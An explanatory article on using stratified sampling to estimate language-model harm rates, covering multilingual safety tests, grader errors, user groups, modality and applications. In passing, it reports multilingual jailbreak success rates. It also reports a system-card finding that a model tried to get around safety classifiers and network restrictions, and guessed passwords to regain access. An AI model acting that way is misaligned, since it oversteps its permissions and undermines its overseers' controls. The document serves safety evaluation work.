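# Stratified sampling for language-model safety claims across languages, users, modalities and applications

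## What a claim about a harm rate asserts

Stratified sampling is a way of estimating a quantity in a population whose members differ a good deal from one another. The statistician divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and adds up the results, weighting each by its group's share of the population. Survey organisations use it to estimate incomes, harvests and voting intentions. Developers of large language models can use it to estimate how often a model causes harm when people use it.

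A model can look safe on average while failing often in a small group of uses. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. A test made up mostly of short exchanges would barely detect this problem.

The table shows the true harm rates for an invented assistant with users in many languages. No real developer would know these rates, but fixing them in advance lets us check each estimate against the truth. Low-resource languages are those with little written text for a model to learn from.

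| Stratum | Share of use | Harm rate | Harmful responses per million of all responses | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 0.00005 | 40 | 38% |
| Other well-resourced languages | 15% | 0.0001 | 15 | 14% |
| Low-resource languages | 5% | 0.001 | 50 | 48% |
| All use | 100% | 0.000105 | 105 | 100% |

The overall rate is about one harmful response in 9,500. A developer could publish that figure in good faith even though a speaker of a low-resource language faces twenty times the risk that an English speaker does. A twentieth of the use accounts for nearly half of the harm. The developer has the budget for a grader, either a person or another model, to mark 30,000 responses as harmful or not. A simple random sample of that size would contain about three harmful responses.

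### The population behind the rate

The denominator of a harm rate is the target population, which is all the uses of the model that the claim covers over a stated period. An example is "all responses that the assistant gives in the three months after release". Naming only "the assistant" does not define a target population. Testers cannot sample future responses, so they draw from an existing list, called the sampling frame, such as a log of last month's prompts.

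A gap between the population a claim describes and the population a test can sample from limits what the test can establish. In its quality guidelines on *Coverage and frames*, Statistics Canada explains that when a survey deliberately leaves out people who are hard to reach, valid inference extends only to the population the survey could reach. If the assistant's log leaves out business customers who forbid the developer to store their data, testers can measure a rate only for everyone else, however many prompts they draw. Other gaps are accidental, as when a log contains duplicates or Hindi written in Latin letters is filed under English. Statistics Canada notes that coverage errors can also have a time dimension, which matters for a product whose users change from month to month.

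A collection of difficult prompts is not a sampling frame for everyday use, so a failure rate measured on it does not estimate how often a model fails its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model scored 91% for compliance with the desired behaviour on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates, 9% in this case, do not represent average traffic.

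### Responses, conversations and users

The harm rate is the share of units in which a defined harm occurs, where the unit can be a response, a conversation or a user. The choice of unit can change the rate by a factor of a hundred. Suppose every user receives 100 responses a week and one response in 10,000 is harmful. If no user receives more than one harmful response, 1% of users are affected that week. If the affected users receive only harmful responses, the figure is 0.01%. The rate per response is the same in both cases, so from it alone we can conclude only that between 0.01% and 1% of users are affected.

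The share of users who show a problem can be several times the share of messages that do. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure signs of distress rather than harmful responses, but the choice of unit affects both in the same way. The suicide figures are harder to compare because their definitions differ. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, but the message figure of 0.05% also counts implicit indicators of suicidal thinking. Anyone comparing two developers' rates should first check that the units and definitions match.

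Some harms, such as the gradual reinforcement of a delusion, build up over many turns, so a grader who judges each response separately might pass them all. The conversation is the natural unit for measuring these harms, and a test of isolated prompts cannot estimate their rate.

Chance affects both which prompts are sampled and how the model responds to them. A language model normally draws its output partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore separates the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs for any one input. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query produces the behaviour in question. The harm rate per response is the average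 of that probability over the target population, and one response to each of many randomly drawn prompts is enough to estimate it.

An average harm rate doesn't show how the risk is spread over queries. A model that gives a harmful answer to any prompt with probability 0.0001 has the same harm rate as a model that always gives one to a particular prompt out of 10,000 and never to the others. An attacker who finds that prompt can exploit the second model more easily. Jones and colleagues therefore separately track the highest elicitation probability among a set of queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful output from the whole set.

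The chance of at least one harmful response grows with use. At the assistant's overall rate of 0.000105, it is already 65% across 10,000 independent responses, and deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A harm rate measures only frequency, so it is the wrong quantity to limit for harms where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

### Average, every stratum, worst stratum

A developer who says "the model rarely causes harm" could be making any of three claims that stratified tests can support. The first is that the usage-weighted average harm rate, which is the rate over all use, is below a limit. The second is that the rate is below the limit in every stratum on a list. The third is that a particular stratum has the highest rate, whatever that rate is.

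If the limit is 0.0002, the assistant's average harm rate is well below it. But the claim that every stratum meets the limit is false, because the harm rate for low-resource languages is five times the limit.

If every stratum's harm rate is below the limit and the strata cover the whole target population, the average must also be below the limit, since an average cannot exceed its largest member. But an average below the limit does not show that every stratum is below it. A stratum with 5% of use could have a harm rate of almost 0.004, nearly twenty times the limit, without pushing the average over the limit by itself. A stratum with 0.01% of use could fail on every response and add only half the limit to the average. A limit on the average therefore protects small groups least, and these are the groups a developer is most likely to have neglected.

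The average is the figure needed by someone who wants to know how many harmful responses to expect next month, but it is of little use to a person who belongs to one of the small strata. Even the claim about every stratum covers only the strata on the list. If the low-resource languages form a single stratum, one of them may be far worse than the rest even when their joint rate is within the limit, just as a small stratum may be far worse than the overall average.

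Identifying the worst stratum means ranking the strata by harm rate, which can be done correctly whether all the rates are tiny or all are alarming. The ranking is useful for deciding where to work next, but it is easy to get wrong. If the developer divides the 30,000 tests in proportion to use, low-resource languages, the worst stratum, get 1,500 of them, and in 22% of repetitions those 1,500 tests produce no harmful responses.

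### The estimator and its variance

To estimate the overall rate, the tester computes the rate in each stratum and weights it by use:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $H$ is the number of strata and $h$ labels one of them. The usage weight $W_h$ is the share of the target population that falls in stratum $h$, and the weights add up to 1. The observed rate $\hat{p}_h$ is the number of harmful responses in the stratum's sample divided by $n_h$, the number of tests in that sample. The hat marks it as an estimate of the true rate $p_h$.

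Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests in each language stratum and finds one harmful response in English, one in the other well-resourced languages and ten in the low-resource ones. Weighting each stratum's rate by its share of use gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.15 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145. Without the weights, 12 harmful responses in 30,000 tests would give 0.0004, nearly three times the weighted estimate, because the low-resource languages received a third of the tests but account for only a twentieth of use.

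The weighted estimate is still off by more than a third, and a single English response is largely to blame. Had it not turned up, the estimate would have been 0.000065. The variance measures this sensitivity to the luck of the draw:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

If a harmful response is scored as 1 and any other as 0, the harm rate is the mean of the scores and $p_h(1-p_h)$ is their variance within the stratum. Dividing by $n_h$ gives the variance of the stratum's observed rate. The weight is squared because multiplying a quantity by $W_h$ multiplies its variance by $W_h^2$. With 10,000 tests in each stratum, the standard error, which is the square root of the total variance, is about 0.00006, more than half the rate the developer is trying to measure. English accounts for 87% of the variance but only 38% of the harm.

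*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the same estimator for model evaluation, with an extra factor of $1 - n_h/N_h$ in the variance, where $N_h$ is the number of units in the stratum. This factor matters when the tester grades a large part of a fixed pool, but it is practically 1 for thousands of tests drawn from millions of uses.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that the stratified estimator is unbiased for any choice of strata and any division of the tests that leaves at least one in each stratum. Unbiased means that the estimator's average over repeated samples equals the true value for the pool. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies this result to strata based on a model's own reported confidence in its answers. The estimate remains valid even if that confidence is badly wrong, because validity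 comes from random sampling within each stratum and from the population weights. Poor strata reduce precision, while wrong weights or hand-picked cases within a stratum bias the result.

Stratified sampling became established through a dispute about censuses. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, defended random sampling within strata against purposive selection, in which the investigator picks groups whose averages match those of the population. Two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had used purposive selection to pick 29 of Italy's 214 districts as a sample of the 1921 census to preserve. The sample matched the country on the seven characteristics they had used but often matched it poorly on others. A tester who picks "typical" prompts by hand runs the same risk. The English statistician Arthur Bowley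 had already used strata, but he sampled each in proportion to its size. Neyman allowed samples of any size and derived the division among strata that minimises the variance of the estimate, now called Neyman allocation. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, point out that the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had proposed optimal allocation before him.

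### What a 95% upper bound means

The variance formula contains the true rates, which the tester does not know. Testers usually substitute the observed rates, but this is unreliable for rare harms. In 61% of repetitions, none of the 10,000 English tests produces a harmful output. The formula then gives English a variance of zero, as though the tester knew its rate exactly.

A safety claim is better based on an upper confidence bound. The tester computes this limit from the sample, using a procedure that puts it at or above the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The idea comes from the same 1934 paper, in which Neyman accepted that some such statements would be false and required only that the frequency of errors stay below a level fixed in advance, whatever the unknown properties of the population.

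The true harm rate in the low-resource language stratum is 0.001. If many testers each draw 3,000 responses from it, about one in twenty will see no harm. Using the rule that zero failures in $n$ tests give a bound of about $3/n$, that tester reports a limit just under 0.001, which is wrong because the true rate is higher. The other testers see at least one harmful response and report higher limits, which are correct. The 95% refers to the share of all testers whose limits are correct, and a tester who sees no harm cannot tell from their own data that their limit is too low.

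So the bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular rate lies below this particular number. Such a probability requires a prior, a distribution over possible rates that the tester adopts before seeing any data, and Neyman designed the procedure to work without one. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. Ten thousand English tests with no harmful output give a limit of 0.0003, six times the true rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies an exact version of such bounds, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to a model's probability of harmful output. When no harmful sample turns up, the interval's lower end is zero, so the data are compatible with any harm rate from zero up to the limit.

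The guarantee also depends on the developer reporting the result whatever it is. A developer who runs the 3,000-response test five times and publishes only the cleanest result has more than a one in five chance of publishing a false bound labelled as 95% confident. The 5% allows only for random sampling error. If the log omits the users who come to harm, or the grader marks harmful responses as safe, a larger sample will only bring the bound closer to the wrong rate.

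## How harm rates differ by language, user group, modality and application

Stratifying a model's uses helps only where harm rates differ between strata. The invented assistant's harm rate is set twenty times as high in low-resource languages as in English. Such a gap measured in a real model may come from the model, from what people ask of it, or from the grader.

A simple product separates these causes. Call a request risky if a harmful answer to it is possible, and suppose the grader never marks a harmless answer as harmful. Then

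$$\text{observed rate}_h = s_h \times r_h \times d_h$$

where $s_h$ is the share of requests in stratum $h$ that are risky, $r_h$ is the share of risky requests that the model answers harmfully, and $d_h$ is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches.

Suppose 1% of English requests are risky and the model answers 0.5% of those harmfully, for a harm rate of 0.00005. In the low-resource languages, 4% of requests are risky and the model answers 2.5% of those harmfully, for a rate of 0.001. Risky requests are four times as common in these languages, and the model fails on them five times as often, so the harm rate is twenty times as high. A tester who uses the same prompts, translated, in every language will find only the fivefold gap, while one who samples from the log will find the full twentyfold gap if the grader is perfect. If the grader catches every harmful English answer but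 only half of those in the low-resource languages, the measured gap shrinks to tenfold.

Researchers usually compare languages with a fixed set of prompts, which holds $s_h$ constant. The results can show that a model behaves differently in two languages, but not how often the speakers of each language are harmed.

### Ten languages and one set of prompts

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), two open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran the test in the period up to February 2025, with Singapore leading. They tested the models in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay,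 Mandarin and Telugu.

The institutes took their prompts from three public test collections and produced over 6,000 new translations, partly by machine. Native speakers checked the translations. A full set held 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking (attempts to make a model disregard its instructions), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless requests on the same themes. A third language model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then judged the same two things, and their judgement was used wherever it differed from the model's.

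One model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model is which. The first model scored above 80% in every language, and the second above 60%. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, but all were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

These figures are not harm rates, because an acceptable response had to be relevant as well as safe. More than a third of the full set also consisted of jailbreaking attempts, which are surely much rarer in ordinary use. The mix of prompts also affects comparisons between languages. A model with 50% acceptable responses on jailbreaking and 90% on everything else would score 76% on the full set, but 90% on a set without jailbreaking. Canada's institute tested Cantonese with 148 prompts and Farsi with 248,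 and neither set included jailbreaking. An average for either language would therefore be higher than one for Japanese even if the model behaved identically in all three. Vij and colleagues note that partly translated languages may be missing from their headline figures.

Among the types of harm tested, protection against jailbreaking was the weakest in every language, especially outside English, and protection of intellectual property was the strongest in most. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's responses to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable. The two models also differed sharply in Kiswahili, by up to 31 percentage points in a category. A language's gap with English therefore depends partly on the model, so a developer cannot infer its own model's gap from a test of another developer's model.

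Japan's institute reports the clearest figures. It tested two models with 251 prompts in each language that tried to override an application's instructions. Against one model, these attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, a gap of about nine standard errors, which is too large to be chance. Against the other, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English, a gap of two and a half standard errors. On 48 privacy prompts, automated grading rated 91.7% of responses acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one response.

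Korea's institute compared the Korean and English responses to each prompt. In 127 cases, the content of the responses differed so that an attack worked only in Korean (98 cases) or only in English (29 cases). If language made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. Because the requests were the same in both languages, differences in what people ask cannot explain the imbalance.

On privacy, English did worse than the other languages, about 8% behind the best of them for one model and 14% for the other. But when many languages are compared, chance alone can produce a gap between the best and worst, even if their true rates are equal. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. The average gap between best and worst was 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language and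 6.5 with 200. The chance gap is somewhat smaller when every language gets the same prompts, as here, but an 8% difference on 148 prompts is still weak evidence that privacy protection is worse in English.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such gaps. The tester shuffles the results among the languages many times, keeping each language's number of cases fixed, and records the best-to-worst gap after each shuffle. If the observed gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, the data are not evidence that the model treats the languages differently. In their simulations, the more common bootstrap interval, which resamples the data within each language, covered a true gap of 10 points in only 64 to 76% of repetitions instead of 95%. It never covered a true gap of zero, because the best-to-worst gap in a sample cannot be negative.

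An average can also hide differences in opposite directions. French and English results differed by only about 1% across all tasks, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking. Treating French as a single stratum would hide these gaps, which is one reason to consider stratifying by both language and type of harm.

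### What changes when the language changes

When a response was acceptable in one language but not in English, or the reverse, the content of the two responses differed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, annotators had judged similar content differently. In Farsi, annotators compared 496 pairs of responses and found 21 in which only the English one was acceptable. When asked about a neighbour who makes unlicensed guns, a model advised the English speaker to avoid contact and call the authorities, but advised the Farsi speaker to talk to the neighbour. In Cantonese, mismatches were equally common in both directions.

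A translated request may differ from the original, so different output does not always mean weaker safeguards. One English prompt was a request for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy". A model that helps with the Malay request has not failed the English test. In the product above, the translator has changed $s_h$, but the result looks like a change in $r_h$.

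Poor comprehension can make a model look safer than it is. Some French responses were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the instruction, and many Telugu responses were harmless only because they were unrelated to the question. If a developer improves such a model's Telugu without improving its safeguards, its harm rate may rise.

The models often replied in the wrong language as well. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Testers therefore have to decide whether to stratify by the language of the prompt or of the response. The prompt's language is the safer choice for a claim about users, because a Telugu speaker who gets an English reply still belongs to the Telugu-speaking population.

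The exercise has other limits, most of which Vij and colleagues acknowledge. They ran some repeat tests in English, Japanese and Mandarin, but analysed only one run per language. Few people annotated each language, and only one annotated Telugu. The prompts came from public collections, which may have been in the models' training data. Both models date from before 2025, so their scores are poor evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

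### Graders that read some languages better than others

The judge model disagreed with the human annotators in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the most disagreement, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The most common cause was that the judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

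A disagreement rate does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Japan's institute published a full cross-tabulation for 400 Japanese responses from each model. In every error about acceptability, the judge had accepted a response that annotators found unacceptable. It flagged 41 of the 81 responses that annotators found unacceptable for one model, and 11 of 30 for the other. A tester who relied on the judge would have reported failure rates of 10.3% and 2.8%, compared with 20.3% and 7.5% from the annotators.

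In Kiswahili, the judge sometimes made the opposite error and marked safe responses as unsafe. If a judge misses unsafe responses in one language and flags safe ones in another, the ranking of the two languages can be wrong even when the disagreement rate in each looks tolerable. A developer therefore has to estimate and correct the judge's errors separately for each language.

Human verdicts are also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Japan's institute also notes that annotators could see both the model's identity and the judge's verdict, which probably led them to agree with the judge more often than independent annotators would have.

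Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems on text in eleven languages. Two of the researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety-detection systems, but the test used public data and openly licensed models. The table shows results for two guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The harmless cases superficially resemble hate speech, for example because they quote it to reject it. The implicit hate cases contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

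| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of implicitly hateful statements in English and about 23% in romanised Hindi. Both models flagged the fewest harmless cases in romanised Hindi, so judging by false alarms alone would suggest that Hindi speakers get the fairest treatment. Each language had between 138 and 145 hateful cases and at least 418 harmless ones, so the largest gaps are well beyond chance. Both models were built to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy, so hate speech is outside their main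 task and the percentages would differ in ordinary use.

A more capable grader can still perform poorly in some languages. Averaged over nine of the languages, the chance that Qwen3Guard ranks a random hateful case above a random harmless one rises from 0.65 for the smallest version to 0.81 for the 8B version. In romanised Hindi it stays at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Translating text into English before grading it may help. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites an experiment on toxic text in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

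### From the 2023 result to newer tests

Concern about language gaps grew after a 2023 study. According to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, the study found that harmful English requests got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. The study tested deliberate attacks on one model that has since been replaced, so the 79% figure is not an estimate for current models. Later studies in the review still found weaker safeguards in languages with less training data, including for people who were not trying to attack the model, but the size of the gap varied with the model and the test.

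A test that needs no grader helps to show whether the model itself is responsible. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. They gave six open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, the same 4,950 prompts in each of 38 languages. For every prompt they had prepared one answer that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed. They then calculated which answer the model found more likely:

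$$\text{score} = \frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \cdots + \log q_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) in the prepared answer. The model gives probability $q_1$ to the first token after the prompt, and each later $q$ is the probability of the next token given the prompt and the answer so far. Averaging stops a longer answer from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the agreeing answer scores higher.

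The sycophancy rate was 11 to 36 percentage points higher in the five least-served languages, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in the 19 high-resource ones. The gap was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5, it was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M showed almost no gap between the high-resource languages and the 14 languages in the middle group, which include Hindi and Tamil. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those 14 languages. Both models were still much more sycophantic in the least-served group.

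The requests were the same in every language and no grader was involved, so the model is the most likely cause of the differences. But a model that could not read Khmer at all might choose between the two answers at random and pick the agreeing one about half the time. A rise from 20% to 50% could therefore reflect poor comprehension instead of sycophancy. Poor comprehension cannot easily explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on safety-critical topics, although awkward translations of the disagreeing answers might. Two annotators checked the translations in each language and agreed with each other 90% of the time. The models also chose between prepared answers instead of writing their own, so these rates do not predict how often users will receive a harmful response.

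The newest commercial models understand many more languages than the systems in these tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists test scores by language for its Claude models. Depending on the model, scores range from 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba, a West African language, and from 97.4% to 99.5% in German. These scores measure capability and exclude questions that safety classifiers blocked, so they do not show whether Yoruba speakers get safer answers. They do suggest that the best of these models will seldom give a harmless answer in Yoruba just because they misunderstood the request.

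### Harms that a translated prompt leaves out

Translated prompts are useful for comparing languages because they keep the request the same, but they cover only the harms that the English prompt writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which an OpenAI open-weight model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A translated English prompt set would test for this only if its writers had heard of the products. The measured harm rates could therefore be the same in English and Hausa even if Hausa speakers faced a danger that English speakers did not.

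A translated prompt can also test for a harm that does not exist locally. One prompt in the joint exercise tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright on a T. S. Eliot work. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where that copyright had already expired, so the prompt no longer tested for copyright infringement.

Testers can adapt translated prompts to local speech, as Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) did for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected literal translations of harmful English prompts, then wrote a second version of each with local phrasing and context. In small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers looked for the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from safe prompts in English. They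 measured how much of that pattern appeared in the other languages, but did not count harmful answers.

In most combinations of language and model, less than 10% of the internal signal seen in English remained, for both literal and localised prompts. Swahili in Llama was the exception, with about 27% for the literal version and 28% for the localised one. Changing the language therefore affected the signal far more than localising the phrasing did. Literal translations may still be inadequate for a safety test, because both versions expressed the same underlying harm and the experiment could not detect harms missing from the English list. A weak internal signal also does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer, since a model may refuse through another mechanism.

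Writing prompts directly in the target language covers the missing harms. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 short prompts written in Albanian, in categories that include self-harm, health, family and academic pressure, four areas the joint exercise did not cover. But prompts written separately in two languages do not match, so a difference in failure rates may reflect harder prompts in one of them. A tester needs translated prompts to compare the model's behaviour across languages and native ones to learn whether it is safe for the people who use it. Native prompts can still miss part of a population, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that theirs, written in standard Albanian, may underestimate risks expressed in dialect or slang.

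### User groups

The same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. For example, a strict diet plan may suit a healthy adult but harm a teenager with an eating disorder. If 2% of the people who ask for such a plan have an eating disorder, a grader who reads only the text may pass every answer, including the 2% that could hurt the person who asked. The grader's catch rate $d_h$ for this group is then zero, and more tests graded the same way will not reveal the problem.

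Sabadin and colleagues also point out that whether a message is harmful can depend on who sends it and to whom. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign of grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but innocent when it comes from an older sibling who is planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset with contrasting pairs of this kind for grooming, coercion or scams. To measure such differences, testers have to give the grader a description of the user along with the text, and vary the description while keeping the text fixed.

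There is evidence that graders judge the same words differently depending on what they know about the speaker. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study of hate-speech classifiers, which were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told human annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. The study concerned social media posts, but a classifier with the same bias would inflate the apparent harm rate among speakers of African American English if it graded their conversations.

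The Albanian prompts convey the type of user through the request itself. Those on self-harm, health and education are written from the perspective of a young or vulnerable person, and those on child exploitation and radicalisation from that of someone with bad intentions. This makes the set more realistic but ties the type of user to the topic. If a model failed more often on the self-harm prompts, a tester could not tell whether the topic or the user's apparent age was the cause. To separate the two, the tester would have to ask the same question both as a teenager and as an adult.

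Developers sometimes treat user groups differently on purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes classifiers that block requests that could serve a cyberattack. People who defend computer systems can apply for verification, which removes some of the blocks. Verified users will therefore receive more answers that would be dangerous if an attacker had them, and a grader who doesn't know about the verification will count those answers as failures. Default and verified users need separate strata, and probably separate definitions of harm.

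Vulnerable groups can also be so small that a random sample includes very few of their messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the developer's 30,000 responses would include about three replies to such messages. If the model answered half of such messages badly, the sample would often contain only one or two failures.

### Modality

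Modality is the form of communication with a model, such as typed text, speech or images. The language studies above all used typed text, and their rates do not carry over to other modalities. A voice assistant may convert speech to text before the model receives it, so a transcription error can turn one request into another. When a model processes sound or pictures directly, its safety training on written examples may not generalize to them, just as safety training in English may not generalize to Khmer. These two failures would need different remedies even if they produced the same harm rate.

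Even within text, a change of script can make a grader fail. One of the systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged any message containing a word from a list of offensive terms. The list's Hindi entries were in the native script, but the Hindi test cases were in Latin letters, and the system flagged none of them, hateful or harmless. The guard models also did badly on these cases, but the test suite had no native-script version, so it is unclear whether the script or the language caused their errors.

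To measure the effect of modality, a tester should present the same requests in each form and compare the results pair by pair, as Korea's institute did for language. Suppose a tester types and speaks the same 1,000 requests, and the model fails on 5 in both forms, on 40 only when they are spoken and on 10 only when they are typed. The failure rates are 4.5% for speech and 1.5% for typing, a difference of 3 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7. Two separate samples of 1,000 would give a standard error of almost 0.8, so pairing adds only a little precision here. Its main benefit is ensuring that the difference isn't caused by the mix of requests. People may well use voice and typing for different purposes, so a difference between logs of spoken and typed requests could reflect what people asked rather than how the model handles each form.

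Graders can misjudge harm when they don't have the full input. A grader who reads a transcript cannot hear that the speaker is a child or in distress, and one who sees only the written reply to a photograph cannot tell whether it identified a stranger correctly. If graders see typed requests in full but only transcripts of spoken ones, part of any difference in harm rates between the two will come from the grading.

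### Applications

The same model can power a chat window, a bank's customer service and an agent that operates a computer. Each application gives it different instructions and different opportunities to do harm, so the same behaviour can produce different harm rates. Some of the jailbreaking prompts in the joint exercise cast the model as a bank's chatbot with access to customers' balances. A model that ignores its instructions there can reveal a stranger's finances, while the same lapse in a chat window without confidential data may do no damage.

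The exercise also differed from real applications in how it gave the model instructions. Developers normally put an application's instructions in a system prompt, a separate text that the model receives before the user's message. The institutes combined the instructions and the user's message into a single text, which Vij and colleagues say made it less clear which instructions should take priority. The high failure rates on jailbreaking are therefore partly due to this arrangement, and an application with a separate system prompt might have lower rates. The comparison between languages is more reliable because the institutes used the same arrangement for all of them.

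Agents can cause harm through their actions even when they write nothing harmful. According to Anthropic's system card, in rare cases during internal use Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions so that it could finish a task. An earlier version of the model, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A grader who read only the final report to the user might have found nothing wrong, and a log of ordinary chats would contain no such cases. Graders therefore have to examine an agent's actions as well as its text, and the natural unit of analysis is the whole task.

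The software around an agent can change its results even when the model and the task stay the same. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 41 known weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The test awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. The model scored 9.62 on average when it worked without interruption, and 10.14 when the software prompted it to keep trying after it had stopped early. The model used mattered far more, since the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 with the same prompting. These scores measure ability and do not show how often either model would help an attacker in practice, because Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for the test.

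Safeguards are part of the application, and they can differ between models from the same developer. Anthropic's cyber classifier for Claude Fable 5 also covers Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic allows searches for weaknesses in source code on Opus 5. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of some class of requests, and a filter stops nine in ten of those answers. Users behind the filter then face a rate of 0.1%, while users of an application without it face 1%. Testing only the model would overstate the first group's risk tenfold, and testing only the filtered product would understate the second group's risk by the same factor.

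## Turning four dimensions into workable strata

Language, user group, modality and application can each change the harm rate, but testing every combination of them would take far more than the developer's budget of 30,000 tests. Ten languages, four user groups, three modalities and eight applications make 10 × 4 × 3 × 8 = 960 combinations, or cells. Showing with 95% confidence that one cell's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a harmful response, close to the 3,000 that the 3/n rule gives. All 960 cells would take 2,875,200 tests, about 96 times the budget. If the developer spread its 30,000 tests evenly, each cell would get 31, and 31 tests without a harmful response would only show with 95% confidence that the cell's rate is below about 9%.

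A bigger budget would not solve the problem, because many cells are almost empty. Suppose 5% of responses are in Kiswahili, 2% go to teenagers, 10% are spoken and 1% come from a banking application. If these traits are independent, one response in a million has all four, so a log of ten million responses would contain about ten of them.

The developer can run enough tests for ten strata at 2,995 tests each. It has to combine the 960 cells into about ten strata without hiding a dangerous group inside a large safe one.

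### Which cells to cross, merge or keep

Crossing two dimensions is useful when they interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. If speech triples the harm rate in every language, a tester can predict the rate for spoken Telugu by tripling the rate for typed Telugu. But if speech recognition works well in English and badly in Telugu, that prediction fails and spoken Telugu needs its own cell. Testers seldom know for certain which dimensions interact, so they must rely on a plausible mechanism or on results from an earlier model. Crossing only language and modality leaves 30 cells.

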